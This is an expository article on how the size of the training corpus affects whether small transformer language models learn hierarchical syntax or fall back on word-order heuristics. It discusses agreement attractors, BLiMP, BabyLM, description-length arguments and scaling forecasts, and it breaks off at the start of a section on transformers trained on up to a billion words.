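# How training-data size affects whether small transformers learn syntax or rely on heuristics

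## Grammatical rules, heuristics and the amount of training text

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Most current ones are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017, and they learn grammar from text in which nobody has marked the subjects, verbs or clauses. The largest have trained on trillions of words and pass a wide range of grammar tests. Transformers trained on only 10 to 100 million words, which is closer to what a child hears, pass many of the same tests. But they often fail when the sentence type is rare, when the words that must match are far apart, or when something between those words suggests the wrong answer.

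These failures may occur because the models have seen too little text to learn the general rule and rely on heuristics instead. A heuristic here is a procedure that gives the right answer on most sentences without using the structure that the grammar depends on.

Linguists care how much text a network needs to learn syntax because of the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which goes back to Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) summarise the argument in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*: the sentences a child hears fit many different rules, yet children reliably arrive at the correct one, so they must have some bias specific to language. A network that learned the correct rule from a child's amount of text, with no such bias built in, would count against the argument, but one that needed thousands of times more text would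 not. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bigger is not always better* that the extra text may contain evidence no child ever gets. Engineers care too, because many languages and specialised fields have no large corpus (body of text).

### Predicting the next word

Training begins with a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, have random values. At each position in a stretch of text, the network gives every item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A training algorithm compares these probabilities with the word that came next and shifts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable next time. After very many such steps, the probabilities fit the text fairly well. Some transformers, such as BERT, instead fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, but the principle is the same.

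The distinguishing feature of transformers is attention, a mechanism that weighs all the earlier words in the context window. Attention lets the network connect a verb with a distant subject, but the design doesn't require the network to represent phrases or clauses.

The usual measure of how far a prediction missed is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a word in its context:

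surprisal(wₜ) = −log₂ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit; at 1/8 it is 3 bits, and at 1/1,024 it is 10 bits. The only objective of training is to lower the average surprisal over the corpus. Grammar matters to this objective only because learning some of it improves the model's predictions.

### Two ways to choose a verb

In English, a present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) gives a harder example, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The subject is the phrase "the keys to the cabinet", and its head noun, "keys", determines its number. The noun "cabinet" belongs to a modifier inside that phrase and does not affect the verb. Agreement is a hierarchical rule, meaning that linguists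 state it in terms of a sentence's phrase structure rather than its word order.

A model could also choose the verb form that agrees with the nearest noun before it. This linear rule is a heuristic based on word order. It correctly gives "are" after "the keys", but wrongly gives "is" after "the keys to the cabinet". Linguists call "cabinet" an attractor, a noun that stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number.

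Suppose a test has 1,000 sentences, and in 50 of them the noun nearest to the verb is misleading.

| Procedure | 950 ordinary sentences | 50 misleading sentences | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agree with the nearest noun | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Guess at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model that follows the heuristic has a nearly perfect overall score. Its failure shows only on the 50 sentences, where it does worse than guessing. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so if a model scores far below 50%, something must be leading it to the wrong answer.

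The proportions in the example are close to real ones. Linzen and his co-authors trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one word at a time, on sentences from Wikipedia. When they gave a network only the nouns before the verb, it still chose the right number about 95% of the time, because sentences are often short and the verb is often right next to its subject. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, so that agreeing with the nearest noun would always have been wrong, these nouns-only networks were wrong 40% to 46% of the time.

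Both procedures improve next-word prediction, and by similar amounts. Suppose a text has the same proportions as the test, and singular and plural verbs are equally common. A model that knows nothing about agreement has an average surprisal of 1 bit for each choice between "is" and "are". A model that agrees with the nearest noun, and is 95% confident in the result, has an average surprisal of 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05), or about 0.29 bits. The hierarchical rule reduces this to zero. The heuristic therefore achieves about 71% of the possible reduction, and learning to remove the remaining 0.29 bits per verb competes with everything else the network has to learn about the text.

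Sentences that fit the correct rule but not the competing heuristic are disambiguating evidence. If a corpus contained none, the rule and the heuristic would score the same on it, and the text would provide no evidence for one over the other. The number of these sentences in a corpus matters a good deal.

Linzen and colleagues compared two training objectives for LSTMs. A model trained specifically to predict the number of the verb was wrong 0.83% of the time. A model trained only to predict the next word was wrong 6.78% of the time, and it did worse than chance on the hardest sentences, which had several attractors. They concluded that next-word prediction did not provide enough signal to learn agreement. Transformers have since done much better with the same objective, but usually with far more text, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the additional text.

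### What makes a construction hard

A hard construction is a sentence type on which the rule and the likely heuristic give different answers. Most hard constructions are also rare, long or full of distracting words. These properties are easily confused with hardness, but some examples have one without the other.

Distance is the number of words between the two items that must match. In "The house that looks so old and badly run down is for sale", eight words separate "house" from "is", yet the nearest-noun heuristic still gives the right verb. A distractor is a word that could wrongly take the place of the right one. "The roses in the vase by the door are red" has two, "vase" and "door", and the heuristic fails. "The roses in the vase by the chairs are red" also has a distractor, "vase", but the heuristic succeeds because the noun nearest the verb happens to be plural. Rarity alone need not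 make the heuristic fail. A model may make a mistake on "The oxen are tired" because it has seldom seen the word "oxen", but the rule and the heuristic give the same verb.

In the network that Linzen and colleagues trained directly on verb number, errors hardly rose as the gap between subject and verb grew to 15 words, as long as the gap contained no nouns. An attractor (a noun of the opposite number to the subject) just before the verb raised errors from 0.4% to 6.5% for singular subjects and from 1% to 5.4% for plural ones. The error rate was highest, at 25%, when the attractor was in a relative clause without an introducing word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill". Function words such as "that" evidently helped the network find the edges of a clause.

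Four other constructions come up constantly in this research.

Question formation turns "The man who did read the book will leave" into "Will the man who did read the book leave?" The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause, "will". The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence and yields "Did the man who read the book will leave?" For a simple sentence such as "The man will leave", the two rules give the same question, so a child who hears mostly simple questions has little evidence for choosing between them. Sentences that distinguish the rules make up less than 0.1% of speech to children by an older count, and 0.22% by Yang and colleagues' count. Even so, the errors children make between the ages of three and five mostly fit the hierarchical rule and hardly ever the linear one.

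Reflexives such as "herself" and "themselves" need an antecedent in the right structural position. "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves" is grammatical, but it would be ungrammatical with "herself", even though "Alice" is the nearest noun. The antecedent must c-command the reflexive, which means that the smallest larger phrase containing the antecedent must also contain the reflexive. The smallest larger phrase containing "Alice" is "about Alice", which does not include the reflexive. The smallest one containing the full subject, "a lot of actresses that thought about Alice", is the whole sentence, which does. A model that matched the reflexive to the nearest noun would choose "herself".

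A filler-gap dependency links a displaced phrase to the empty position where the listener interprets it. In "Brett knew what many waiters find", "what" is the object of "find" but comes three words before it, leaving the position after the verb empty. Replacing "what" with "that" makes the sentence ungrammatical, because "find" then lacks an object. A model that relied on short word sequences might well favour the ungrammatical version, because "knew that" is so common.

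Islands are parts of a sentence that a filler cannot move out of. "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is grammatical. "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" uses the same seven words but is ungrammatical, because the gap is inside "after seeing", an adjunct clause (an optional clause that modifies the main one). A heuristic such as "a question word needs a missing object somewhere later on" accepts both questions. Adults do not normally tell children which questions are impossible, so children have to work out the restriction from sentences that obey it.

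### Minimal pairs, BLiMP and BabyLM

Researchers mostly test for such knowledge with minimal pairs, each made up of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that differ in one respect, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so the grammatical sentence then also has the lower total surprisal. The two sentences must be similar in length and word frequency, because longer sentences and rarer words lower the probability regardless of grammar. In a variant, researchers give the model a shared beginning, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and compare only the probabilities of "are" and "is".

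The most common collection is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, called paradigms, and grouped them into 12 grammatical phenomena, including agreement, reflexives, filler-gap dependencies and islands. They wrote sentence templates, and a program filled them from a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes this procedure for producing uniform and often implausible sentences. To check the pairs, the team had 20 people judge five from each paradigm. The majority judgment matched the intended answer on 96.4% of the pairs, and individual judgments matched it 88.6% of the time. Later work usually takes the individual figure as the human baseline.

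A BLiMP score is an average over 67,000 pairs, many of which a simple heuristic can solve. "These casseroles disgust Kayla" has no attractor, so a model can choose the right verb by looking one word back. The calculation for the 1,000 sentences therefore applies to BLiMP as well, and scores on individual paradigms are more informative than the overall score.

BabyLM, a yearly challenge that began in 2023, limits training text to 100 million words in its "Strict" track and 10 million in its "Strict-Small" track. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the 2026 corpus contains 28.4 million words of speech to children, 25.5 million from children's stories, 21.8 million from film subtitles and 15.3 million from the Simple English Wikipedia. Nearly all the rest is recorded dialogue between adults. Entrants may use their own text instead. *A retrospective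 analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best BLiMP scores from such models are about 81% for 10 million words and 86% for 100 million.

### How much text is a lot

The BabyLM limits of 10 million and 100 million words come from estimates of what children hear. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) puts this at between about 100,000 and a million words a month, or 6 to 60 million by the age of five. Yang and colleagues cite two other estimates for the same age, 15 to 55 million and 10 to 35 million. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) equates 10 million words with the first two to five years of life. The 100 million limit is a rounded-up maximum for a 12-year-old. For a five-year-old, 10 million words is on the low side and 100 million is too many, even in a talkative household.

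Recent large models are trained on far more text. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on up to 15 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reports using more than 32 trillion for its 2026 V4 models.

A token is the unit that a model reads and predicts, and it may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text up. The 12.5 trillion training tokens of *Motif 3* (2026), a model with a strong Korean component, would come to more than 15 trillion under any of the other tokenizers that its developers tried. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), 24 million words of conversation with children became about 47 million tokens, nearly two per word. Llama 3's tokenizer produces fewer tokens per word, averaging 3.94 characters per token on English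 text, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). If an English word takes up five or six characters, Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens would be 10 to 12 trillion words of English, though about 17% of the corpus was computer code. Under any of these conversions, the corpus is roughly 100,000 times the size of the larger BabyLM corpus.

Corpus size also differs from the amount of text a model processes, because training can make many passes, or epochs, over the same corpus. The winner of the first BabyLM challenge made hundreds of passes, though Wilcox and colleagues found in a follow-up experiment that most of the benefit came within the first 20. The challenge's current rules cap the total text processed, including repeats, at 100 million words for the smaller track and a billion for the larger, which usually means ten epochs.

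Repeating a corpus gives the network more chances to learn from each sentence, but it adds no new sentences. Suppose that sentences average ten words and that one in 1,000 is a question that distinguishes between the two auxiliary rules. A corpus of 10 million words contains about 1,000 such questions, and ten epochs of training repeat each of them ten times. One epoch on a corpus of 100 million words takes the same amount of processing but includes about 10,000 different questions.

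The number of parameters is also a separate quantity. GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, exists in four sizes from 117 million to 1,558 million parameters, all trained on the same corpus. The amount of computation used in training depends on the number of parameters, the size of the corpus and the number of epochs. Here, a small-corpus model is one trained from scratch on about 100 million words or fewer, and a large pretrained model is one trained on billions to trillions of words. Large pretrained models nearly always have more parameters and use more computation as well, and they train on a different kind of text, so simply comparing the two groups cannot show that the amount of text caused any difference in their results.

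### Four explanations for the failures

According to the data-size explanation, small-corpus models fail on hard constructions because they have not seen enough text to learn the general rule, and more text of the same kind would lead them to it. According to the text-composition explanation, the corpus has too few or none of the sentences that distinguish the rule from the heuristic, and the right 10 million words might teach the rule when an ordinary 100 million do not. A third explanation is that the model has too little capacity to represent the rule, or that its inductive bias (its preference among generalisations that fit the training data equally well) favours the heuristic. Finally, the test results may be misleading, because a model could fail a pair for reasons unrelated to the rule, such as an odd choice of words, or pass it without having learned the rule.

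These accounts are not mutually exclusive, and the first two are hard to separate in practice. Ten times as much ordinary text contains about ten times as many of the rare, informative sentences. If a model then improves, the cause could be the total amount of text or the number of those sentences. Determining which requires experiments that change one while holding the other fixed.

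## Why a small corpus may favour a heuristic, in theory

The data-size explanation assumes that a learner would settle on a heuristic when text is scarce and on the rule when text is plentiful. Information theory gives one reason why this would happen. The rule takes more information to state than the heuristic, and it saves information only on sentences where the heuristic fails. A small corpus may contain too few of those sentences to offset the difference.

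### What a rule costs and what it saves

Hsu and Chater (2010), in *The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition*, applied this argument to English, using the principle of minimum description length. Under this principle, a learner chooses the grammar that gives the shortest total description:

total length = L(grammar) + L(text | grammar)

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the grammar, and the second is the number needed to write down the text using the grammar. In the most efficient code, an item with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the second term is the total surprisal of the text under that grammar. Hsu and Chater compare a complex grammar to an expensive but energy-efficient appliance, which pays for itself only if it is used enough.

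Suppose the rule takes c bits more to describe than the heuristic, and each disambiguating sentence takes b bits less to encode under the rule. After k such sentences the rule has saved k·b bits, so it gives the shorter total description once

k·b > c

As an illustration, if c = 500 and b = 5, the rule and the heuristic break even at k = 100 disambiguating sentences. A saving of 5 bits on a sentence means that the rule makes it 32 times as probable as the heuristic does. The amount of text that contains 100 disambiguating sentences depends on how rare they are.

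| Frequency of disambiguating sentences | Sentences to break even | Words, at ten per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 100 million |

An ideal learner would switch abruptly from the heuristic to the rule. Minimum description length is equivalent to Bayesian inference with a prior that halves a grammar's probability for each extra bit of length, so the odds in favour of the rule are 2^(k·b − c). The odds are about 1,000 to 1 against the rule after 98 disambiguating sentences and about 1,000 to 1 for it after 102.

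Corpus size matters here only because it determines k. Adding 100 suitable sentences to a million-word corpus would favour the rule as much as collecting 10 million words of ordinary text. The calculation therefore fits both the text-composition and data-size explanations.

### Estimates for real restrictions

Hsu and Chater estimated these quantities for 19 restrictions in English by comparing a grammar that includes each restriction with a simpler one that also allows the sentences it rules out. For example, English speakers say "I donated some money to the museum" but not "I donated the museum some money", although both patterns are fine with "give". A learner who treats the two verbs alike expects the pattern with "to" only about 20% of the time, so encoding that pattern takes log₂(1/0.2), or 2.3 bits, each time "donate" appears in it. A grammar with a separate entry for "donate" assigns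 the pattern a probability of 1, so encoding it takes no bits. The learner can therefore infer that a sentence type is impossible from its continued absence, without being told.

The estimates below use the spoken part of the British National Corpus (about 10 million words) and the lower of two estimates of each rule's encoding length. The last column converts Hsu and Chater's reported frequencies into words of speech.

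| What the restriction rules out | Cost of the rule (bits) | Saving per occurrence (bits) | Occurrences to break even | Words of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jimmy is shorter than she's" | 112 | 1.6 | 71 | 90,000 |
| "I'm gonna the store" | 112 | 1.0 | 108 | 6 million |
| "I donated the library a book" | 45 | 4.9 | 9 | 8 million |
| "Who do you think that called mom?" | 248 | 0.1 | 2,643 | 490 million |
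| "Which team do you wanna win?" | 158 | 0.4 | 386 | 1.9 billion |

The amounts differ by a factor of about 20,000. The last two restrictions depend on where a question's gap is, and even an ideal learner would need far more than 100 million words to learn either one. Frequency is only part of the reason. The relevant questions with "think" are over four times as common as uses of "donate", but each one saves so little that the learner needs thousands of them.

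The individual figures are rough. The estimate for the restriction on "that" is 68 million words instead of 490 million if it is based on the spoken part of an American corpus. Assuming a larger overall grammar lengthens the encoding of every rule in the table, doubling it for "donate". Hsu and Chater also note that the wording of a rule can change the result a great deal. A more general restriction applies to more sentences, so the learner meets evidence for it more often.

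### The assumptions behind the calculation

The calculation assumes a learner that can represent both the rule and the heuristic, compares them, and prefers the shorter total description. Training a transformer instead adjusts its parameters in small steps, without making this comparison, and may never reach a rule that would have given a shorter description. Hsu and Chater therefore treat their results as an upper limit on what is learnable, because a real learner may need more text than the ideal one. The value of c is also hard to determine for a transformer. It would depend on how easily the network's parameters can encode the rule, and a rule that is short in a linguist's notation could need a long encoding there.

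Another assumption is that all the other sentences are neutral. If the rule also improves predictions on those, the learner needs fewer relevant sentences to favour it. Errors in the text raise the number needed. If one in ten of the relevant sentences contained a mistake that favoured the heuristic by 5 bits, the average saving would fall from 5 bits to 4, and the learner would need 125 sentences instead of 100. The sentences must also differ enough from one another. A learner that met the same question 100 times could keep the heuristic and store that question as an exception, which would probably take fewer bits than the rule.

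### Evidence from the rest of the grammar

The assumption of neutral sentences is probably the least realistic. Phrase structure helps describe many constructions at once, so a learner may acquire it from common sentences and then apply it to rare ones. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, tested this idea on sentences that adults said to Adam, an American boy whose transcripts are in CHILDES, a public database of conversations with children.

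They replaced each word with its part of speech, which left 21,671 sentences in 2,336 distinct patterns. They then compared several types of grammar:

- A flat grammar is a list of all the patterns. It fits the corpus perfectly but is very long.
- A regular grammar builds a sentence in one direction, each step depending on the current state. It has no phrases that can appear as units in different places.
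- A context-free grammar builds phrases out of smaller phrases. One set of rules for noun phrases can serve for subjects, objects and the nouns after prepositions.

They also included a minimal grammar that allows any part of speech to follow any other. It is very short but fits badly.

For each grammar G of type T, they calculated how probable it was given the data D:

p(G, T | D) ∝ p(D | G) · p(G | T) · p(T)

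The first factor measures how well the grammar fits the sentences, and the second is higher for simpler grammars. The third was the same for all types of grammar, so the learner had no initial preference for phrase structure.

To see how the preference depends on the data, Perfors and colleagues made six versions of the corpus. The smallest contained only the eight patterns that occurred at least 500 times, which averaged 1.6 words. Each larger version had a lower frequency threshold, and the largest included all 2,336 patterns, which averaged 6.6 words. A more elaborate grammar can save hardly any space when the alternative is a list of eight short patterns, but it can save more when the list has 2,336 patterns that repeat the same noun phrases.

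They concluded that an ideal learner could infer phrase structure from ordinary speech to children without a built-in preference for it. The advantage of context-free grammars grew as the sentences became more complex. However, the larger versions of the corpus contained rarer and longer patterns as well as more data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of corpus size. The learner also knew every word's part of speech in advance, and the team compared grammars they had written by hand or found by a limited search. The result concerns the type of grammar, not any particular rule. These context-free grammars do not relate a question to the corresponding statement, so a learner that preferred them would not necessarily move the right auxiliary.

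Structure shared between constructions can reduce the data needed to learn each one. Suppose five constructions each need a rule that takes 500 bits to encode, but 400 of those bits describe phrase structure that all five share. Once the learner has acquired four of them, the fifth adds only 100 bits. At 5 bits per sentence, it needs 20 disambiguating sentences instead of 100. If one sentence in 10,000 is disambiguating, the corpus needs 2 million words instead of 10 million. Ahuja and colleagues later extended this kind of Bayesian comparison to transformers.

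### How often the relevant sentences occur

*What Exactly do Children Receive in Language Acquisition?* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often filler-gap dependencies occur in speech around children. It combined two automatic parsers to detect three constructions and locate the gap in each, using 57 English corpora in CHILDES. Main-clause questions were about ten times as common as embedded questions ("I wonder who praised the student") or relative clauses ("the professor who praised the student"). Object gaps were more common than subject gaps in both kinds of question, but the two were about equally common in relative clauses.

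They also give counts for the speech to children in the 10-million-word BabyLM corpus, which comes to 360,146 sentences and about 2.1 million tokens.

| Construction | Sentences | Share of all sentences | Tokens of text per 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main-clause questions | 69,214 | 19.2% | 3,000 |
| Relative clauses | 5,850 | 1.6% | 36,000 |
| Embedded questions | 3,765 | 1.0% | 56,000 |

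The detector's category of main-clause questions also includes yes/no questions, which have no displaced question word. Zhou and colleagues checked the detector against a finer hand annotation of 56,461 utterances. These contain 4,464 main-clause questions with an object gap, or one in 13 utterances, but only 247 relative clauses with a subject gap, or one in 229.

All of these constructions are far more frequent than one sentence in 10,000. But a sentence can contain a filler-gap dependency without being disambiguating evidence. "Who did he trust?" fits both the correct restriction on islands and the heuristic that a question word needs a missing object later in the sentence. Decisive cases can be rare. In Hsu and Chater's counts from the British speech, questions relevant to the restriction on "that" occur about once in 185,000 words, and relevant uses of "want to" about once in 5 million.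 At ten words per sentence, that is one sentence in 18,500 and one in 500,000, so the illustrative rates of one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 are realistic for some constructions.

If the hierarchical rule requires 500 bits (c = 500) and each sentence that distinguishes the two auxiliary rules provides 5 bits (b = 5), an ideal learner needs 100 such sentences. If they make up 0.22% of sentences, as Yang and colleagues counted, 100 of them occur in about 45,000 sentences, or 450,000 words. The learner would therefore have the hierarchical rule well before 10 million words. If a transformer trained on 10 million words still moved the first auxiliary, a shortage of relevant sentences could explain it only if the rule required much more than 500 bits for the network or each sentence provided much less than 5.

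Zhou and colleagues also tested whether evidence for one construction helps models learn another. They removed all examples of one construction from the speech to children, trained 15 models on the rest, and compared them with models trained after removing the same number of random sentences of the same length. In models with the Llama design, removing a construction lowered the scores for that construction more than for the other two, so learning each one seemed to depend largely on its own examples. In models with the GPT-2 design, removing embedded questions did not significantly affect the scores for them, possibly because the models could generalise from the much more common main-clause questions. Models seem to transfer less between constructions than the argument from phrase structure would suggest, at least when trained on about 2 million tokens.

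### A threshold in BERT

An ideal learner is predicted to switch abruptly at a certain amount of data. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) looked for something similar in transformers. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which weigh the other words differently, and in trained models some heads line up with grammatical relations. Other researchers had watched such heads appear during training, when the number of training steps and the amount of text seen usually increase together. Catteau and colleagues separated the two by training many models on fixed data sets of different sizes.

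They used BERT-Small, a network with four layers of eight attention heads each that learns to fill in hidden words. The data sets contained 1,000 to 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens from books and Wikipedia, for a total of 128,000 to about 7.7 million tokens. Every model trained for 10,000 steps of 256 sequences, or 2,560 passes over the smallest data set and about 43 over the largest. The same words were hidden on every pass, so repetition provided no new examples. The team repeated each run with five random seeds and evaluated each model at the point where it predicted unseen text best, before it began to overfit (to fit peculiarities of its training data at the expense of new text).

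To measure syntax, the researchers used 1,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* in which linguists had marked each word's parent, the word it depends on. In "The keys open doors", the parent of "the" is "keys", and the parent of "keys" is "open". For every head, they counted how often the strongest attention link from or to a word connected it with its parent. The best head's score was low for small data sets and rose sharply within a certain range of sizes, where prediction also improved abruptly. In longer runs, models trained on small data sets overfitted early and never developed heads that tracked parents. The jump also appeared at other learning rates (sizes of the parameter shifts), though at a data-set size that depended on the rate.

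This is good evidence that the amount of distinct text can limit the syntax a transformer learns, even with plenty of training steps. But the jump occurred below 7.7 million tokens, which is less than the smaller BabyLM corpus. Models trained on 10 million words or more have probably passed this threshold, so their failures on hard constructions must have another cause or a higher threshold. The experiment also measured mostly easy cases. The team separately examined the four most common relations, those of determiners, prepositions, compound nouns and subjects. In the first three, the parent is usually a nearby noun, which an attention head could often find by position alone. Testing whether a model uses such a head to choose the right verb requires experiments that alter or remove the head.

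### A model in which stronger features come first

To explain the jump, Catteau and colleagues analysed a much simpler system that they could solve mathematically. Its input is a sequence of L tokens, each a list of D numbers. All the tokens are random noise except one, in an unknown position, which also contains a signal made up of a few hidden directions, or features. The task is to pick out that token. The network is a single attention layer with H heads, and its output is

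f(X) = (1/H) · Σₕ softmax(X·kₕ / √D)ᵀ X

Here X is the sequence and kₕ is the one vector that head h learns. Softmax turns the match between kₕ and each token into weights that add up to 1. A head whose vector points along a feature gives more weight to the token that contains that feature. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty of strength λ on large vectors.

In the analysis, the number of training sequences N and the dimension D grow without limit while their ratio, α = N/D, stays fixed. This ratio represents corpus size. When the features differ in strength, the solution changes at a series of thresholds in α. Below the first threshold, the heads find no feature and the network fits only noise. Above it, they align with the strongest feature, and at each later threshold they also align with the next strongest. In simulations with 4,000 dimensions, four heads and features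 of strengths 5 and 4, the trained networks closely matched these predictions.

When λ is large, the condition for learning the first feature takes a simple form:

α·C > λ

C measures how sharply the average error curves downward as a head begins to align with the feature. The condition has the same form as k·b > c: evidence that grows in proportion to the data must exceed a fixed amount. C also determines how long a network takes to find the feature when it trains on a stream of new data. Some sudden improvements during training may therefore reflect thresholds in the amount of data.

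A second version of the model more closely resembles the choice between a heuristic and a rule. One feature always points the same way, while the other randomly flips direction between sequences. A single head can use the constant feature, but using the flipping one requires two heads, one for each direction. With little data, both heads learn the constant feature and the error falls gradually. Past a threshold amount of data, the heads separate and the error falls further. When the penalty is weak, the heads also differ in an intermediate range, but only because they have fitted different noise. Different attention patterns alone therefore do not prove that a network has found real structure.

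The theory uses a method from statistical physics that averages over random data sets by imagining several copies of the trained network. The calculation relies on an assumption called replica symmetry, which means that all pairs of copies are equally similar. Mathematicians have proved this assumption for simpler learning problems but not for this one, and Catteau and colleagues consider it least certain when the penalty is weak. Their simulations agree with the theory in the cases they tried.

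The model's distance from real syntax is a bigger problem. The model has one attention layer, while BERT-Small has four, with other components between them. Its noise tokens are independent of each other, and nothing in the sequences corresponds to a phrase or a clause. Its weak features also differ from rare constructions, because a weak feature contributes a little to every sequence, while a rare construction is absent from most sentences and may matter a lot when it occurs. The theory gives no way to calculate the strength of a syntactic rule such as an island restriction.

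The evidence for a series of thresholds in natural language is limited. In BERT-Small, the four common syntactic relations all emerged at about the same data-set size. Catteau and colleagues found a series in an artificial task closer to language modelling, where a transformer predicted the next token from three groups of earlier positions. As the data set grew, the trained networks used first the most informative group and then the others. Less common syntactic relations could still have higher thresholds, and they suggest testing these.

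They also compared the attention layer with the best possible method for the same data, which could detect the features with fewer samples. A network can therefore need extra data because of its design, even when the text contains enough evidence.

### When the network is too small

More data cannot help a network that is unable to represent the rule. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers on strings from artificial context-free grammars, which can supply unlimited text. Their hardest main grammar has seven levels, with only three symbols at each level below the top. A typical string is about 250 symbols long, and because the same few symbols occur everywhere, a short stretch rarely reveals its structure. They scored each model by having it generate or complete strings and checking by computer whether the grammar allowed the results.

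The models trained on 4.9 billion tokens, nearly all of them in new strings. A transformer the size of the smallest GPT-2 (86 million parameters in this version) could learn the hardest grammar if it had a suitable way of representing positions, but much smaller transformers could not. A shortage of text cannot explain their failure, since the supply of new strings was practically unlimited. Among networks of the same size, those that encoded the distance between tokens did better on the harder grammars than the original GPT-2 design, which gives each position its own code.

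For English, the same experiments make a lack of capacity look less likely. Allen-Zhu and Li derived a grammar from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences annotated with their phrase structure. A transformer with only 135,000 parameters generated strings that followed this grammar about 95% of the time, and one with 1.3 million reached 99%. Models trained on small corpora are often far larger. For example, the GPT-2 models that Zhou and colleagues trained had 705 million parameters.

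However, this English grammar describes sequences of parts of speech, not words. Allen-Zhu and Li also left out every rule that occurred fewer than 50 times in the treebank, partly to save computing time, and they note that including rare rules would require a larger transformer and longer training. Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) caution in *What's in a Tree?* that the relevance of such artificial hierarchies to real text remains underexplored. A network large enough to learn the common phrase structure of English may therefore still be too small to learn the rare constructions on which models trained on small corpora fail.

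## Test scores as the training corpus grows

If models trained on small corpora fail on hard constructions because they have seen too little text, training the same kind of model on more text should raise scores on those constructions. Several teams have tested this with corpora of 1 million to 1 billion words. Average scores rise, though by less with each tenfold increase in corpus size. Scores on some hard constructions rise little or not at all between 10 million and 100 million words.

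### A forecast from LSTMs

Early results were discouraging. In *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019) trained 125 LSTMs on Wikipedia text to measure the effect of more training data, combining five corpus sizes, from 2 million to 80 million words, with five network sizes and five samples of text. Their agreement tests used only very common verbs, so that even the smallest corpus would contain both forms of each.

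With 10 million words or more, the models chose the right verb over 99% of the time when it came directly after its subject. With an attractor in between, as in "the author next to the guards has books", accuracy rose steadily with corpus size. Accuracy on other constructions levelled off. When a relative clause separated a reflexive from its antecedent, as in "The manager that the architects like doubted himself", accuracy stayed between 61% and 76% regardless of corpus or network size. Agreement in "the authors laugh and have books" did not improve beyond 10 million words. The only noun before the second verb is the subject, so the nearest-noun heuristic would get this sentence right, and something else must have caused the errors.

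Van Schijndel and colleagues then estimated how much text an LSTM would need to match people. They assumed that each doubling of the corpus removes the same share r of the remaining errors. If the error rate is e₀ at N₀ words, the error rate at N words is then

e(N) = e₀ · (1 − r)^log₂(N/N₀)

The amount of training data a model needs to match human accuracy depends heavily on how much each doubling of the corpus reduces its errors. Suppose a model has a 30% error rate after training on 80 million words, and people have a 5% error rate. If each doubling removes 20% of the remaining errors, the model needs about eight doublings, or 21 billion words, to match people. If each removes 10%, it needs 17 doublings, or about 10 trillion words. At 5%, it needs 35 doublings, or more than 10¹⁸ words.

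The main estimate uses the value of r from the step between 20 million and 40 million words, which brought the largest improvement after the initial jump from 2 million to 10 million. The table compares this estimate with one based on the next doubling.

| Construction | Tokens to match people (r from 20 to 40 million words) | Tokens to match people (r from 40 to 80 million words) |
|---|---|---|
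| "the movie that the guards like has drama" | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| The same construction without "that" | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| "the authors laugh and have books" | 9 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10²² |
| Reflexive across a relative clause | 6 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10²³ |

For the reflexives, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 500 billion. The team found no evidence of a general improvement when the corpus grew from 10 million to 20 million words or from 40 million to 80 million, so a single doubling is a poor basis for estimating r.

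Two transformers of the time, the first GPT (trained on a billion words) and BERT (trained on 3.3 billion), did no better than the LSTMs in seven of ten agreement tests. Since then, transformers have replaced LSTMs, and training corpora have grown much larger. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens exceed the main estimate of the data needed for six of the eight constructions on which the LSTMs trailed people. But the forecast was for LSTMs, so results from transformers cannot confirm or refute it. Even models trained on trillions of tokens have not solved a few BLiMP paradigms.

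### Transformers trained on up to a billion words

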